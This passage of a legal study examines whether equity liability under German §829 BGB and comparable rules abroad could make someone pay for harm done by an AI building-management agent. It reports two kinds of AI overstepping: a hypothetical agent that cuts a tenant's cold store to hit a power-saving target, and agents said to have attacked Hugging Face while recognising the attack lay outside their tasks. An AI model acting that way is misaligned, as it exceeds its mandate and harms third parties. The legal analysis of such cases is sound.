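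The German rule on voluntary insurance works oddly in this variation. If the wholesaler still has €200,000, the man's €1 million policy cannot help to establish a claim, so the wholesaler gets nothing. If the wholesaler has nothing and the judge accepts the gap in means as sufficient, there is a claim without the policy. The judge can then consider the policy when setting the amount, which can raise the award from €15,000 to the full €200,000. Under Wagner's approach, the judge would consider the policy in both situations.

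The fourth case needs slightly different facts, because the law does not require liability insurance for throwing a switch. Suppose the man was out hunting when the episode began and shot at the building's transformer. German hunters must have liability insurance. Car keepers must too, but if he had driven a car into the transformer, the keeper's strict liability would normally cover the goods, and the wholesaler would not need section 829.

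The Federal Court of Justice based its exception on the purpose of car insurance. Lower courts would probably extend it to hunters, because the law requires their insurance mainly to protect other people. Even if they do, the insurance would only help to establish the gap in means between the parties. The judge must still find that fairness requires payment for spoiled stock, and could reasonably decide either way, so the outcome depends more on the judge here than in the other cases.

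In the last case the wholesaler has no loss left to claim for. If the policy had an excess of €5,000, the wholesaler could still claim that sum, at the judge's discretion. Otherwise a man with €5 million pays nothing because the wholesaler was insured. Kötz and Wagner's reason for protecting an uninsured child from the victim's insurer does not fit him very well, since he could easily bear the cost, though he too was not to blame.

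## Whether an AI agent can be compared to a person without capacity

The man in version A can owe the wholesaler money on grounds of equity because the German drafters wrote section 829 for people in his condition. They did not write it for software, so in version B the wholesaler's lawyer would have to argue by analogy, which requires an oversight by the lawmakers and comparable interests. The argument would go roughly like this:

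1. A human who cut the power as the agent did would have committed a tort.
2. The law cannot blame the agent.
3. The wholesaler has no claim against anyone else.
4. When an incapable person leaves a victim in this position, the law lets a judge order payment if equity demands it.
5. No relevant difference separates the incapable person from the agent.

If all five premises are true, a judge should be able to order payment in version B as well. That conclusion leaves open who would pay. The question does not arise in version A, because the man who threw the switch has his own bank account.

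### Testing the premises on the cold store

The opening premise applies the test of the imagined adult to software. If a caretaker were at the manager's controls with the agent's instructions, he would have to stay under the monthly target and keep the tenants' equipment running. He would be at least negligent if he switched off the cold store on a Saturday to save electricity, so the premise holds on these facts.

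The outcome depends on the facts. Judges compare a human defendant who was ill with a careful person in the same circumstances but without the illness. Suppose the building's wiring plan wrongly listed the cold store's circuit as the heating of an empty office. A careful caretaker with the same plan would have switched it off too, so the wholesaler would get nothing. If the plan was right and the agent misread it, the judge would leave that mistake out of the comparison, much as a judge would leave out the voices the man heard. *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Hacker, 2018) gives an example of such a mistake. A cleaning robot takes a table with a tree-shaped stand for a real tree further away, bumps into it and breaks a €500 vase. Nobody could have predicted that particular error from outside, but a human cleaner would have seen a table.

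Some German lawyers doubt that software can behave wrongfully at all. Schwartz (2025), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, a book on liability for self-driving vehicles, reports Schulz's objection to applying employer's liability to machines. That rule presupposes that somebody else has broken a duty. Schulz argues that a court cannot establish this for a system incapable of fault, and that trying to do so blurs the line between liability for fault and liability for merely causing harm. Schwartz replies that a court can measure a machine's behaviour against an objective standard. For vehicles, he considers the traffic rules, the abilities of a human driver and the average performance of comparable technology, and settles on a standard that combines human and technical elements. If he is right, the imagined adult is one usable standard among several.

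Austria's supreme court, the OGH, held in August 2021 that section 1310 requires unlawful conduct in all its variants, so a wholesaler there would also have to show it.

The law cannot blame the agent or the man, but for different reasons. The man is a legal person, and only his illness prevents an ordinary claim against him. Even if the agent understood right and wrong perfectly, the wholesaler could not sue it, because software cannot be a defendant. Section 829 makes up only for missing capacity, and the agent also lacks legal personality.

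Sari (2020), in *Yapay Zekânın Sebep Olduğu Zararlardan Doğan Sorumluluk*, finds the same obstacle in Turkish law, where the victim has no claim against an AI system because it is not a person. Sari also reports the view that a fully autonomous system might be responsible for its own acts if it could understand them. Such a system would be at fault, so equity liability would again not fit. The comparison with a person without capacity therefore holds only if an agent is enough like a person to act wrongfully but not enough like one to be blamed.

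Hacker criticises other writers for not properly separating the question whether a machine is comparable to a human helper from the question whether it can be at fault. Most German proposals treat the agent as somebody's helper. In contract law the principal answers for the helper's fault, so a helper that cannot be at fault is a problem. Section 829, by contrast, applies only if the person who caused the harm cannot be at fault, and this is the main attraction of the equity analogy.

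The wholesaler also has no other claim in version B, but only because the facts exclude the usual ones. In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, Beckers and Teubner describe the same gap, in which nobody is liable if all the humans involved took care. The gap is much smaller for self-driving vehicles, because German law makes the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable up to a statutory maximum, whether or not a human is driving. No such statute covers a program that runs a building. For self-driving vehicles, Schwartz therefore needs other claims mainly for losses above the maximum, which may explain why he deals with section 829 in one paragraph.

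Schwartz also examines the rules that a lawyer would try before equity. One is employer's liability. The reason for it is that whoever delegates work to expand their own activities should bear the risks of organising it. Many German writers would apply this rule to software, but the manager in version B can use the employer's defence because he chose and supervised the agent with care.

Supervisor liability does not apply because no statute or contract obliges the manager to supervise the agent. A pet's keeper is strictly liable, but the keeper of a working animal can avoid liability by proving that they took due care. An agent that runs a building for a business is more like a working animal, such as a guard dog, than a pet.

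German courts have refused since 1912 to extend strict liability statutes by analogy, because these statutes are exceptions to fault-based liability and list the cases they cover. Section 829 of the Civil Code is also an exception, yet the courts have extended it several times. An analogy to section 829 therefore faces a lower initial hurdle than an analogy to the liability of pet owners.

Under existing law, equity liability applies to only a small group of people and does not cover the careful driver on the ice. To win, the wholesaler's lawyer must show that version B should be treated like the case of the psychotic man rather than that of the driver. The agent resembles the psychotic man, but the property manager resembles the driver.

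The lawyer must also show that lawmakers left the gap by accident. Schwartz accepts this for employer's liability, because lawmakers had not regulated autonomous software despite its dangers. This argument was more convincing before September 2022, when the European Commission proposed new directives on defective products and on liability for AI. Judges have less reason to assume that a gap is accidental if it remains after lawmakers have debated the subject at length.

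### Who is supposed to lack capacity?

Somebody who suggests applying section 829 to AI may mean one of three things, and each leads to a different defendant.

The agent itself may take the place of the man in the plant room. It cut the power and cannot be at fault, so it would owe the compensation. Only this reading matches the five premises as they stand. Its practical weakness is that the agent owns nothing and would first need some legal status and assets.

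On another reading, the human user is the one who lacks capacity. While the agent runs, the property manager has no more control over the cold store's power than a man having a seizure would, so the law should treat the manager as if he lacked capacity. This is the version German scholars have discussed. According to Schwartz, Hanisch in 2010 and Günther in 2016 both considered and rejected making users of automated systems liable under section 829 by analogy.

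Schwartz agrees with them. He writes that the analogy would require a court to equate operating a self-driving vehicle with being unable to form a free will or with being a minor. The keeper of such a vehicle is not unconscious, and there is no apparent reason to give the keeper the protection the law gives minors.

The claim in version B fails for the same reason. Section 827 concerns a person's state at the time of the harmful act. The manager's act was to install the agent, and he was awake when he did it, though he may well have been asleep when the power went off. Unlike the driver with the brain haemorrhage, to whom the courts extended section 829, he also gave up control deliberately, expecting to save money. The nearest rule for people who knowingly give up control is the one about drink, which treats them as if they had been negligent. If a judge applied that rule by analogy, the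 manager would owe the full €200,000 and section 829 would have no role. Few people would accept that result, because carefully installing a suitable product is not much like getting drunk.

None of this affects the reading in which the agent is the incapable actor, because whether the keeper is awake and an adult has no bearing on whether software can be at fault. A judge could accept all of Schwartz's paragraph and still hold that the agent's position resembles that of the psychotic man. An opponent of that view needs other arguments, for instance that software cannot owe a debt or that it is too different from a person. The German scholars' published rejection of the analogy is therefore narrower than it may seem.

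The third possibility is to treat the company behind the agent like a child's wealthy parents. German courts have sometimes made a child pay because the parents had money. A developer that trained the agent and earns money from it seems to have at least as strong a connection to it as a parent has to a child, and usually has more money.

The comparison fails because the judgments in those cases made only the child the debtor. In version B there is no child to order to pay, so the company itself would have to be the debtor. It would then be liable without fault for the conduct of another, which goes further than the practice that Schneider and Wagner already criticise in the case of parents.

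It is also unclear which company corresponds to the parent. Suppose the property manager's firm is worth €300,000 and the developer is worth €5 billion. The manager set the monthly target, gave the instructions and watched the trials, so he resembles the parent who looks after the child day to day. A comparison of means would favour choosing the developer, since €200,000 is 0.004 per cent of its wealth, but the developer may never have heard of the building. If the judge chooses the developer because it can pay, the choice again rests on wealth alone, which could not distinguish the injurer from the rich woman across the road.

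Companies, unlike parents, put agents to work for profit, which is a good reason to make them pay. But that reason holds even if the company is poor and the wholesaler rich, so it supports something like employer's liability and makes the comparison of means irrelevant.

### The debate outside Germany

Swiss and Austrian lawyers have mostly discussed whether AI can count as a helper. Lohmann and Preßler (2021), in *Die Rechtsfigur des Erfüllungsgehilfen im digitalen Zeitalter*, describe the Swiss discussion as far less advanced than the German one. Loacker examines several ways of extending the Swiss equity rule by analogy, all for cases about humans: people who could not control themselves, people who could not have recognised the danger, incapable victims, breaches of contract, and behaviour that is not an act in the legal sense.

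In Austria, Kronthaler's *Analoge Anwendung von § 1313a ABGB auf technische Hilfsmittel* (2019) deals with robots and AI under the rule on people whom a debtor uses to perform a contract. *Haftungsfragen beim Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ifsits, Minihold and Roubik, 2020) discusses robots as helpers in tort law and animal keepers' liability as a model for robots.

Italian writers come closer to the subject, because article 2047 of their code makes the supervisor of an incapable person liable and also allows the fair indemnity. Cerea, in *Responsabilità civile e sistemi "intelligenti"*, calls applying articles 2047 to 2049 by analogy an avoidable distortion of those rules. Ruffolo also rejects the analogy, but sees a possible role for the articles on dangerous activities and on things in someone's custody. Articles 2047 to 2049 cover the liability of supervisors, parents, teachers and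 employers as well as the indemnity. An objection to treating a company as a supervisor would not automatically apply to the indemnity, which rests on equity.

In a thesis, Zimatore discusses article 2047 directly after the question of what capacity an "electronic person" would have. That order makes sense if the agent is meant to be the incapable actor, because an agent would need some legal status before anyone could ask whether it was capable. Zimatore considers article 2049, on employers, as an alternative.

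In Turkey, Sari would apply article 71 of the code of obligations if the harm comes from a business that poses a considerable danger, and the ordinary rules on fault in all other cases. This proposal does not include equity liability under article 65. A Turkish wholesaler with a careful property manager would therefore get nothing unless a court regarded the agent or the building as considerably dangerous.

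The five premises are thus a reconstruction of the best case for the analogy, not a summary of a theory defended by an established group of scholars. The German critics focused on the user, and the Italian critics rejected a group of articles as a whole, so the case against treating the agent itself as the incapable actor has to rest mostly on the purposes of section 829.

### Differences between an incapable person and an agent

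The most convincing explanation of the excuse was that it protects vulnerable people from ruin over something they could not help. Software has no livelihood to lose. Since the excuse exists because of human weakness, it seems odd to apply its exception to a machine.

A defender can argue that this difference favours compensation. The rich psychotic man has to pay because he does not need the protection, and an agent never needs it, so there is even less reason to leave the loss with the wholesaler. This answers the view that the agent's lack of vulnerability is a reason for paying nothing. But if there is no reason for leniency, the injurer should pay the whole loss, as a sane adult would, and the judge need not compare anyone's means. French law already holds the psychotic man himself liable for the whole loss. The argument therefore supports full liability rather than compensation on grounds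 of equity.

The protected minimum is a smaller obstacle to the comparison. It only limits how much a liable person has to pay, and it can be zero for a machine, which has no needs or dependants. Fischer's view of a dead injurer's estate already allows for a defendant with no needs of its own.

Children also differ from AI agents in that they grow up, whereas someone designs an agent. The law is lenient with a six-year-old partly because children have to make mistakes to become careful adults. However, section 829 also covers people with dementia, who will not regain their capacity, so it cannot require a prospect of improvement.

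The contrast between growing and being designed is also less sharp than it sounds. Mayrhofer's *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (2023) compares the autonomy of humans, animals and machines. She understands autonomy as independence, which comes in degrees and depends on the ability to perceive one's surroundings and to learn from instruction or experience. Children, dogs and AI agents can all be autonomous in this sense. She also discusses decisions by all three that nobody could have foreseen, and regards unpredictability as both a risk and an opportunity for innovation.

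Design also matters because the threat of liability influences a developer, whereas Kötz and Wagner's argument for comparing means assumes that it does not influence the injurer. Suppose a developer's agents spoil a store of goods worth €200,000 every year, and a single technical change costing €50,000 would prevent this permanently. A developer that has to pay for the goods will make the change, and one that does not may leave the agents as they are. The change is worth making whether the developer is richer or poorer than the wholesaler. But if liability depends on the economic gap, a developer that is poorer than the people its agents are likely to harm has no reason to make it.

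The best reply is that the developer in version B was careful, so by assumption it had already taken every reasonable precaution, and the threat of liability could not have made it more careful. This is correct for the precautions known at the time. But a developer that pays for accidents nobody could have prevented also has a reason to look for new precautions, and to think about where it should sell agents at all. The psychotic man would not respond to the same threat in any way. This difference between the two cases undermines the premise that nothing relevant separates them.

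"Incapacity" may also be the wrong word for an agent that works faster and more accurately than most adults. For example, an agent that manages a building may keep its electricity bills lower than a human manager would.

Legal incapacity has little to do with skill, though. A skilled engineer in a psychotic episode may quickly find the right switch and still be unable to understand that he should leave it alone. An older child's capacity depends on insight into the wrong and into its own responsibility. Loacker points out that German law does not require the self-control to act on that insight, so a twelve-year-old who knows he must not touch the switch but cannot resist has capacity.

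The agents that attacked Hugging Face are hard to compare to a person without capacity. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks, and attacked anyway. If that reasoning is a fair guide to how they reached the decision, they are more like a twelve-year-old who knows he is doing wrong than like a person who understands nothing. A court that took the comparison with children seriously might conclude that such an agent has capacity, in which case section 829 would not apply to it directly.

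The defender replies that insight also includes understanding that one will have to answer for one's acts. A child can learn this, since it can grow up owing the money. An agent can produce a sentence about responsibility, but nobody can make it pay, and its owner can delete it. On this view the agent is still incapable, but in a different way. The man cannot understand a duty that the law could enforce against him, whereas the agent may describe the duty well but cannot be held to it by law.

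Skill raises a different difficulty when the agent is safer than people. Suppose that agents of this type spoil stock in one building in 10,000 each year, and human caretakers in one in 1,000. The agent's conduct in version B was still worse than a careful caretaker's would have been that weekend, so the opening premise remains true. Yet the analogy would give the wholesaler a claim after the agent's accident, which is rarer, and in many cases no better claim after a human caretaker's, which is more common. Mayrhofer compares risks more broadly when she discusses whether a product's design is defective. She compares the machine's risks with those of human and animal agents and of competing machines, and also weighs the costs and benefits of particular safety measures. Her method assesses a type of agent, so it does not fit section 829, which applies to a single act, here the agent's conduct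 that weekend.

In discussing the liability of supervisors, Schwartz finds it morally questionable to equate a self-driving vehicle with children or disabled people, and cites Hanisch on the point. The doubt would apply at least as strongly to section 829, which covers the liability of incapable people themselves. However, an analogy does not have to equate them in every respect. Ulpian compared a madman with a falling tile without implying anything about the madman's worth. Still, a legislature could write a rule for agents without describing a machine as a sort of disabled person.

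The last difference concerns the people around the agent. Mayrhofer studies one person's liability for the independent behaviour of someone or something else. German law places liability for human helpers on the principal, for animals on the keeper, and for machines on the producer and the user. She thinks nobody can fully control the danger from animals, but she does not think this is true of human helpers.

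The man in version A acts on his own account, with no principal, keeper or producer, and he is not liable under section 829 if a supervisor can pay. The rule was made for harm with nobody else behind it. The agent in version B always has at least two parties behind it, one that built it and one that put it to work. The wholesaler's difficulty is that both were careful. A defender of the analogy would treat this as a reason to look past them to the agent, while a critic would ask whether being careful should be enough to avoid liability when people send out something that acts on its own.

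## Paying for an agent that owns nothing

If a court disregards the careful manager and developer in version B and treats the agent itself as the incapable actor, it has to compare the agent's means with the wholesaler's. The wholesaler has €200,000 left after the loss and the agent has nothing, so the wholesaler, as the richer party, has no claim under German law.

Unlike the man on a disability pension, who is poor but can own things, software cannot own anything, and whatever an agent earns belongs to the people who run it. Before a judge could order an agent to pay, lawmakers would have to either let it hold assets or make an insurer or a fund pay on its behalf. In either case, somebody would have to provide the money.

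### A legal person made of software

The best-known proposal is in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). This resolution asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. An electronic person would have its own assets and debts, and would have to make good any damage it caused.

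The resolution was more cautious than its reputation suggests. Parliament listed the electronic person last among six options for the Commission to examine, and added that for the time being responsibility must lie with a human. It also described a smart robot as having "at least a minor physical support". An agent that controls a building's switches might just meet that condition, but a purely online agent would not. The Commission did not take up the idea of an electronic person, and in October 2020 Parliament itself recommended starting from the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

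Parliament did not want victims to receive less merely because a machine had caused the harm, but it made an exception for damage to property. It also imagined a public register where anyone could look up a robot's fund and the limits of its liability for property damage. The wholesaler has lost only property, so a cap could have applied to its claim.

Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, support a special status of this kind. They would add a third category to the German Civil Code, beside human beings and bodies such as companies, and give robots only the rights and duties they need for legal dealings. They think full legal capacity would go too far, since lawyers would then have to ask whether a robot can marry or inherit. Compulsory insurance, or a fund to which producer and operator contribute, could cover damages. They also report the objections that it may be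 impossible to locate the AI that did the damage, even with a register, and that a fund does not reliably protect victims against insolvency.

One history of non-human defendants describes landowners in ancient Asia Minor who sued a river after their fields flooded. The river lost, and its fine was paid from ferry fares. Like an AI agent, the river owned nothing, so the cost fell on the people who used it.

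Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, distinguish two kinds of legal person that they think the debate often confuses. Companies are "fictional" persons, which the law creates to organise relations between people and can abolish. Human beings have what the United Nations calls legal identity, which the law only recognises, and which brings basic rights such as life and freedom from slavery. An agent of the company type would be little more than a named bank account. An agent with legal identity could hardly be a building manager's property, and might even be able to claim a protected minimum for its own upkeep.

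Paying the wholesaler requires only the company type. Alexander and colleagues expect the law's treatment of AI systems as objects to come under strain as the systems become more human-like, but they accept that today's difficult liability cases may be manageable without a change. Hawighorst's dissertation on the grounds for creating an electronic person, *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), also examines legal culture, moral values and practical usefulness separately, and deals with the liability gap under usefulness. An agent with no moral claim to a legal status could therefore still receive one because the status helps victims.

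### Teubner's narrower status and Auer's reply

Gunther Teubner wants to give software agents only partial legal capacity, meaning a legal status limited to particular functions, such as concluding contracts for somebody else. As Auer (2019) explains in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, Teubner's test requires software to make decisions under uncertainty, and these must be decisions that nobody can predict beforehand or correct afterwards. The software does not need intelligence, feelings or consciousness.

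In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, Beckers and Teubner propose giving an AI agent partial legal capacity while holding its principal liable for what it does, as employers are for their employees in many countries. They criticise proposals to make an electronic person itself liable. The agent's limited status lets a court find that it behaved wrongly, but whoever put it to work pays. In version B that is the property manager, whether he is rich or poor.

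Auer thinks partial capacity is neither necessary nor suitable. She argues that courts can hold somebody responsible without inventing a new legal person. Product liability applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form. Unpredictability is a technical risk that also exists in construction and road traffic, and she sees no reason why it should give software rights and duties. She expects courts to define more objective duties for those who program and use agents, and to adjust the rules on who has to prove what.

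Her second point is about incentives. Liability influences people because they dislike losing money. She asks why anyone would program an agent to worry about its fictitious capital when they could program it not to do the harmful thing. A developer who wants the cold store to stay cold can write that into the agent's instructions or block its access to the switch, and putting €100,000 in the agent's name adds nothing to those measures.

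This is a convincing argument about deterrence, but it does not defeat equity liability, which was never meant to influence the psychotic man either. Auer's remark about chance is harder to answer. Losses that nobody is responsible for ordinarily stay with the owner of the damaged thing, and she thinks most damage is of this kind and goes uncompensated without scandal. The obvious reply is that somebody ran the agent to save money, which is a reason to make the manager pay, whether or not the agent has an account in its own name.

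### Who fills the account

An agent's assets could still influence the person who provided them. If the manager had to deposit €200,000 in the agent's name and could take back whatever remained when he stopped using it, he would watch the agent carefully because his own money would be at stake. The effect depends on the size of the deposit. *The Death of Liability* (LoPucki, 1996) compares the liability system to a poker game in which each player risks only the chips in front of them. An owner who gives an agent few assets of its own similarly risks very little.

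Suppose the manager's firm is worth €300,000 and he gives the agent €5,000. The table shows what the wholesaler would recover if the agent had to pay for its own wrongful conduct, leaving aside any comparison of means.

| Legal position | Manager was careful | Manager was careless |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no legal status | Nothing | €200,000 |
| The agent is liable as well as the manager | €5,000 | €200,000 |
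| The agent is liable instead of the manager | €5,000 | €5,000 |

In the bottom row, the agent shields its owner. The wholesaler gains €5,000 when nobody was at fault and loses €195,000 when the manager was. One option on Parliament's list came close to this. It would have let manufacturers, programmers, owners and users limit their liability if they paid into a compensation fund or jointly took out insurance. This can be fair to victims if the fund is large, but if the legislature sets the contribution too low, it in effect lets careless people buy an exemption from liability.

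Company law has long had the same problem. A German limited company, or GmbH, needs share capital of €25,000, an eighth of the wholesaler's loss, and founders can set up a smaller variant with one euro. Forster and Rieder discuss an "E-GmbH", a company with a liability fund that would be liable for the robot, but think it an artificial detour that would introduce the problems of company law. An owner could also run a separate agent in every building and withdraw its earnings each month. Hawighorst seems less worried about such manoeuvres, since she discusses them under the heading "(no) risk of abuse".

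The shield would be even stronger under equity liability, because the agent would owe nothing unless it were markedly richer than the victim. An agent with €200,000 could pay for all the spoiled goods, but the wholesaler also has €200,000 left, so there would be no economic gap and no award. Even with €600,000 in the agent's account, the result would be in doubt. Nobody set the psychotic man's wealth with a lawsuit in mind, but the owner would decide whether the agent could ever be liable by choosing how much money to give it.

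Gerhard Wagner objects in *Robot Liability* (2018) that electronic persons would move the cost of accidents onto users and away from the manufacturers who design the algorithms. The property manager would have to fund the agent, although only the developer can change how it weighs an electricity target against a tenant's freezer. Wagner thinks lawmakers should concentrate on product liability. He sees a use for electronic persons only if buyers come to combine hardware and software from different makers on a large scale. The victim could then make a single claim, and the robot's liability insurers would bear the trouble and risk of recovering the money from whoever was responsible.

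Some of the cost might return to the developer through insurance premiums. If insurers charged more for agents with a bad record, a dangerous agent would be harder to sell. Insurers would need reliable accident figures for each product, though, and these may never accumulate if the developer replaces its model every few months.

### When the agent's only asset is a policy

Compulsory insurance avoids tying up a large deposit for every agent. Parliament took car insurance as its model, but noted that motor policies cover human acts and failures. A policy for robots would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. The annex to the resolution suggests that producers could be required to buy the cover. As with cars, a fund would pay where there was no insurance.

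In version B, however, the manager and the developer owe nothing, so liability policies in their names would not help the wholesaler. The insurance needs a rule that creates a debt, and German equity liability could provide one, because the Federal Court of Justice lets compulsory cover count towards whether there is a claim at all. Suppose a statute required every agent to carry liability insurance and a court applied section 829 to the agent by analogy. The analogy already assumes that a careful adult would not have cut the power, that the agent cannot be at fault and that nobody else has to pay. The judge would then go through three more steps:

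1. The agent needs nothing for its own support, so there is no protected minimum.
2. The agent owns nothing except its cover, so its means are the policy.
3. The circumstances as a whole must require payment.

The last step is the only real obstacle. In the cyclist's case, the court warned that compulsory insurance is not enough by itself, since liability without fault has to remain an exception. It remains one for human defendants because few people lack capacity, and fewer still cause harm while driving or hunting, for which the law requires insurance. Every AI agent, however, would both lack capacity and be insured. The judge would also find no illness, small pension or dependent child to weigh in a particular agent's favour, so a judge who refused an award against one insured agent would have little reason to grant one against another.

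Courts would therefore more or less have to award compensation either nearly always or nearly never. They might still reject claims for trivial or purely commercial losses. But refusing compensation in general would defeat the purpose of the insurance, which lawmakers would have made compulsory to protect victims. The court counted car insurance because it is compulsory for the same reason.

A €1 million policy gives the agent five times what the wholesaler has left. The insurer can pay the full €200,000 without hurting anyone.

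With a €100,000 policy, the result depends on what the judge compares. If the judge compares the policy limit with the wholesaler's remaining €200,000, the agent is the poorer side and the wholesaler gets nothing. Whoever bought the smaller policy has then avoided the claim by doing so. If the judge asks which side would feel the loss more, the agent feels nothing and the wholesaler has lost half its wealth. The insurer then pays €100,000, and the wholesaler bears the other €100,000.

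The table adds a supermarket chain that has lost goods worth the same amount.

| Policy and victim | Judge compares totals | Judge compares who feels the loss |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million; wholesaler with €200,000 left | Up to €200,000 | €200,000 |
| €100,000; wholesaler with €200,000 left | Nothing | €100,000 |
| €1 million; supermarket chain with €50 million left | Nothing | €200,000 |

Comparing the two sides' total wealth makes little sense when one side is an agent, because a policy limit is not wealth that anyone lives on. Judges would probably ask who feels the loss, much as the Austrian Supreme Court does when it says that an insured person can bear a loss very easily. But an agent never feels a payment, so this comparison always favors the victim. The insurer pays however careful the manager and the developer were, and however rich the victim is. Equity liability then becomes strict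 liability up to the policy limit.

This liability still differs in one way from that of a car's keeper, who may have to pay even for faultless driving. If the building's wiring plan had been wrong, the agent's insurer would owe nothing, because a careful caretaker would have made the same mistake.

A lower policy limit would save the person paying the premium very little but could leave victims with large losses. If agents of this type spoil goods worth €200,000 in one building in 10,000 each year, full cover costs an average of €20 per building per year, before the insurer's expenses and profit. A €100,000 limit halves that to €10. The manager would save €10 a year, and a wholesaler whose goods were spoiled would lose €100,000.

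These averages assume that accidents happen independently, as car crashes mostly do, but copies of one agent share their flaws. If 10,000 buildings ran the same software and a faulty update made every copy cut the power on the same weekend, insurers would owe €2 billion against yearly premiums of €200,000. They would respond with low limits for any single event, exclusions or much higher prices, and cover might be thinnest for the accidents that do the most damage.

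### Funds

A compensation fund can pay a victim even when nobody is liable for the harm. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes guarantee schemes modelled on those that protect customers when financial firms fail. The AI industry would finance them wholly or partly. Victims could claim when the agent's conduct or the type of damage was unforeseeable, or when a lawsuit would be too expensive or complicated. A scheme would therefore cover the wholesaler in version B, as well as victims who suspect carelessness but cannot afford to prove it.

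Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer a fund to extending strict liability, which they consider too punitive for developers and which they think avoids the foreseeability problem without solving it. Beckers and Teubner reserve their fund for networks of AI systems where nobody can tell which component caused the harm, and would finance it partly before the damage and partly after. A single agent such as the one in version B would still fall under their rule on principals.

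How contributions are calculated determines whether a fund also encourages care. Parliament left open whether to create one fund for all robots or one for each category, and whether producers should pay once, when they put a robot on the market, or regularly during its life. A single payment cannot rise when an agent starts to cause accidents, and a common fund makes the producers of harmless agents pay for the others. Regular contributions based on each product's record would avoid both problems but require more administration. None of these versions requires comparing the wholesaler's wealth with the agent's.

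### What jurors do with the machine's share of the blame

Giving legal status to an agent with no money can also harm victims who would otherwise have a good claim, because judges and juries may assign the agent part of the blame. American juries often divide fault between the parties in percentages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people assign blame when one of the parties they can blame is a generative AI system. They recruited 199 American adults online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and gave each of them two of four invented cases, which produced 398 sets of answers.

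In a case resembling version B, two small businesses share a web server. One owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website without mentioning the other's files. The system finds the server full, assumes that old records are unimportant and deletes them, which costs the other owner $100,000.

The participants first divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company behind the AI system and the system itself. The researchers then explained that the system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last round, the researchers explained some legal rules on who pays, and a calculator converted each answer into dollars.

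Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one. In the deleted-files case, 37 per cent of the answers did so. One participant gave the system 65 per cent of the fault and the company none, since the company had not been directly involved in the deletion.

When the system was no longer available to blame, its share did not simply pass to the company. Nguyen and colleagues examined the 97 sets of answers that had blamed the system. Suppose a participant first gave the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the system 15. If the company took over the system's whole share, it would have 55 per cent, and the victim's and user's shares would not change. In 71 of the 97 sets (73 per cent), the victim or the user ended up with a larger share than the participant had first given them.

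But a participant may simply scale up the other three shares in proportion, which gives roughly 12, 47 and 41 per cent, without changing their opinion of anybody. Compared with proportional scaling, the victim or the user gained extra blame in 26 of 95 sets (27 per cent), and the victim in 13. The lower figure is the better evidence that people look for somebody else to blame. Some of the extra blame may still come from people changing their minds, because no comparison group divided the fault again with the system still on the list.

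Local rules determine how much each party pays under these percentages. Suppose that in version B the manager and the developer had both been slightly careless, and a legislature had made the agent an electronic person without assets. A jury gives the agent 60 per cent of the fault, the developer 30 and the manager 10. In American states where each defendant pays only its own share, the wholesaler receives €80,000 and loses the agent's share of €120,000. If the court spreads the missing share over the others in proportion, the developer pays €150,000 and the manager €50,000. Under joint and several liability, the wholesaler can demand the whole €200,000 from either of them, and the two divide the cost between themselves.

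A victim who was partly at fault may also have to bear some of the missing share. Nguyen and colleagues cite a California case, *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), in which the court divided an insolvent defendant's share two to one between the injured driver, who was 20 per cent at fault, and another defendant, who was 10 per cent at fault. German law protects the wholesaler better. Under section 840, people responsible for the same damage are each liable to the victim for all of it, so an agent's lack of money would reduce the award only if lawmakers also limited its owner's liability.

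Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for everyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The last round of the experiment gives little sign that jurors would then invent fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid, which is a common worry. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who had to pay, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned about such thresholds. But the participants did not know how much money anybody had, and a juror who knows that the user is bankrupt may behave differently.

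The recommendation would protect the wholesaler if either the manager or the developer had been careless. On the original facts of version B, neither was careless, so neither owes the wholesaler anything and joint liability would not compensate it.

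## Objections to making compensation depend on wealth

An agent without money cannot pay the wholesaler, so suppose a legislature instead lets judges order the deployer or the developer to pay when fairness demands it, even if both were careful. Judges would then compare the means of parties that have assets. In version B, the wholesaler has €200,000 left, the property manager's firm is worth €300,000, and the developer is worth €5 billion.

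Most objections to such a rule are older than AI agents. German judges argued over several of them when deciding whether a poor defendant should owe less than a rich one for the same suffering, and economists have long studied people who do not have to pay in full for the harm they cause. Some of the objections also apply to the psychotic man in version A. Others arise only because companies make calculated decisions and are often far richer than the people they harm.

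### Predicting the award

Making compensation depend on wealth makes it harder for a business to predict what its agent's accidents will cost. Suppose that a carefully run agent still has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of spoiling goods worth €200,000. If the manager must always pay in full, the expected cost is €1,000 a year, and an insurer can add its expenses and quote a premium. If a court instead decides what is fair given the parties' wealth, the expected cost could be anywhere from nothing to €1,000, depending on the judge. It also changes when a struggling tenant replaces a prosperous one or when the manager has a good year.

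In BGH (2014), the second criminal senate of Germany's Federal Court of Justice proposed that judges ignore the parties' finances when setting awards for pain and suffering, a proposal the joint senates rejected two years later. One reason the senate gave was that nobody had worked out when a victim's wealth should raise the sum, lower it or make no difference. In the case before it, the trial court had expressly considered the finances of the victim and of the defendant, who earned €860 a month, and had awarded €5,000, but the senate could not tell whether their finances had raised or lowered the award. Section 829 is clearer about the effect of the injurer's wealth, which always makes liability more likely, but it is no clearer about amounts.

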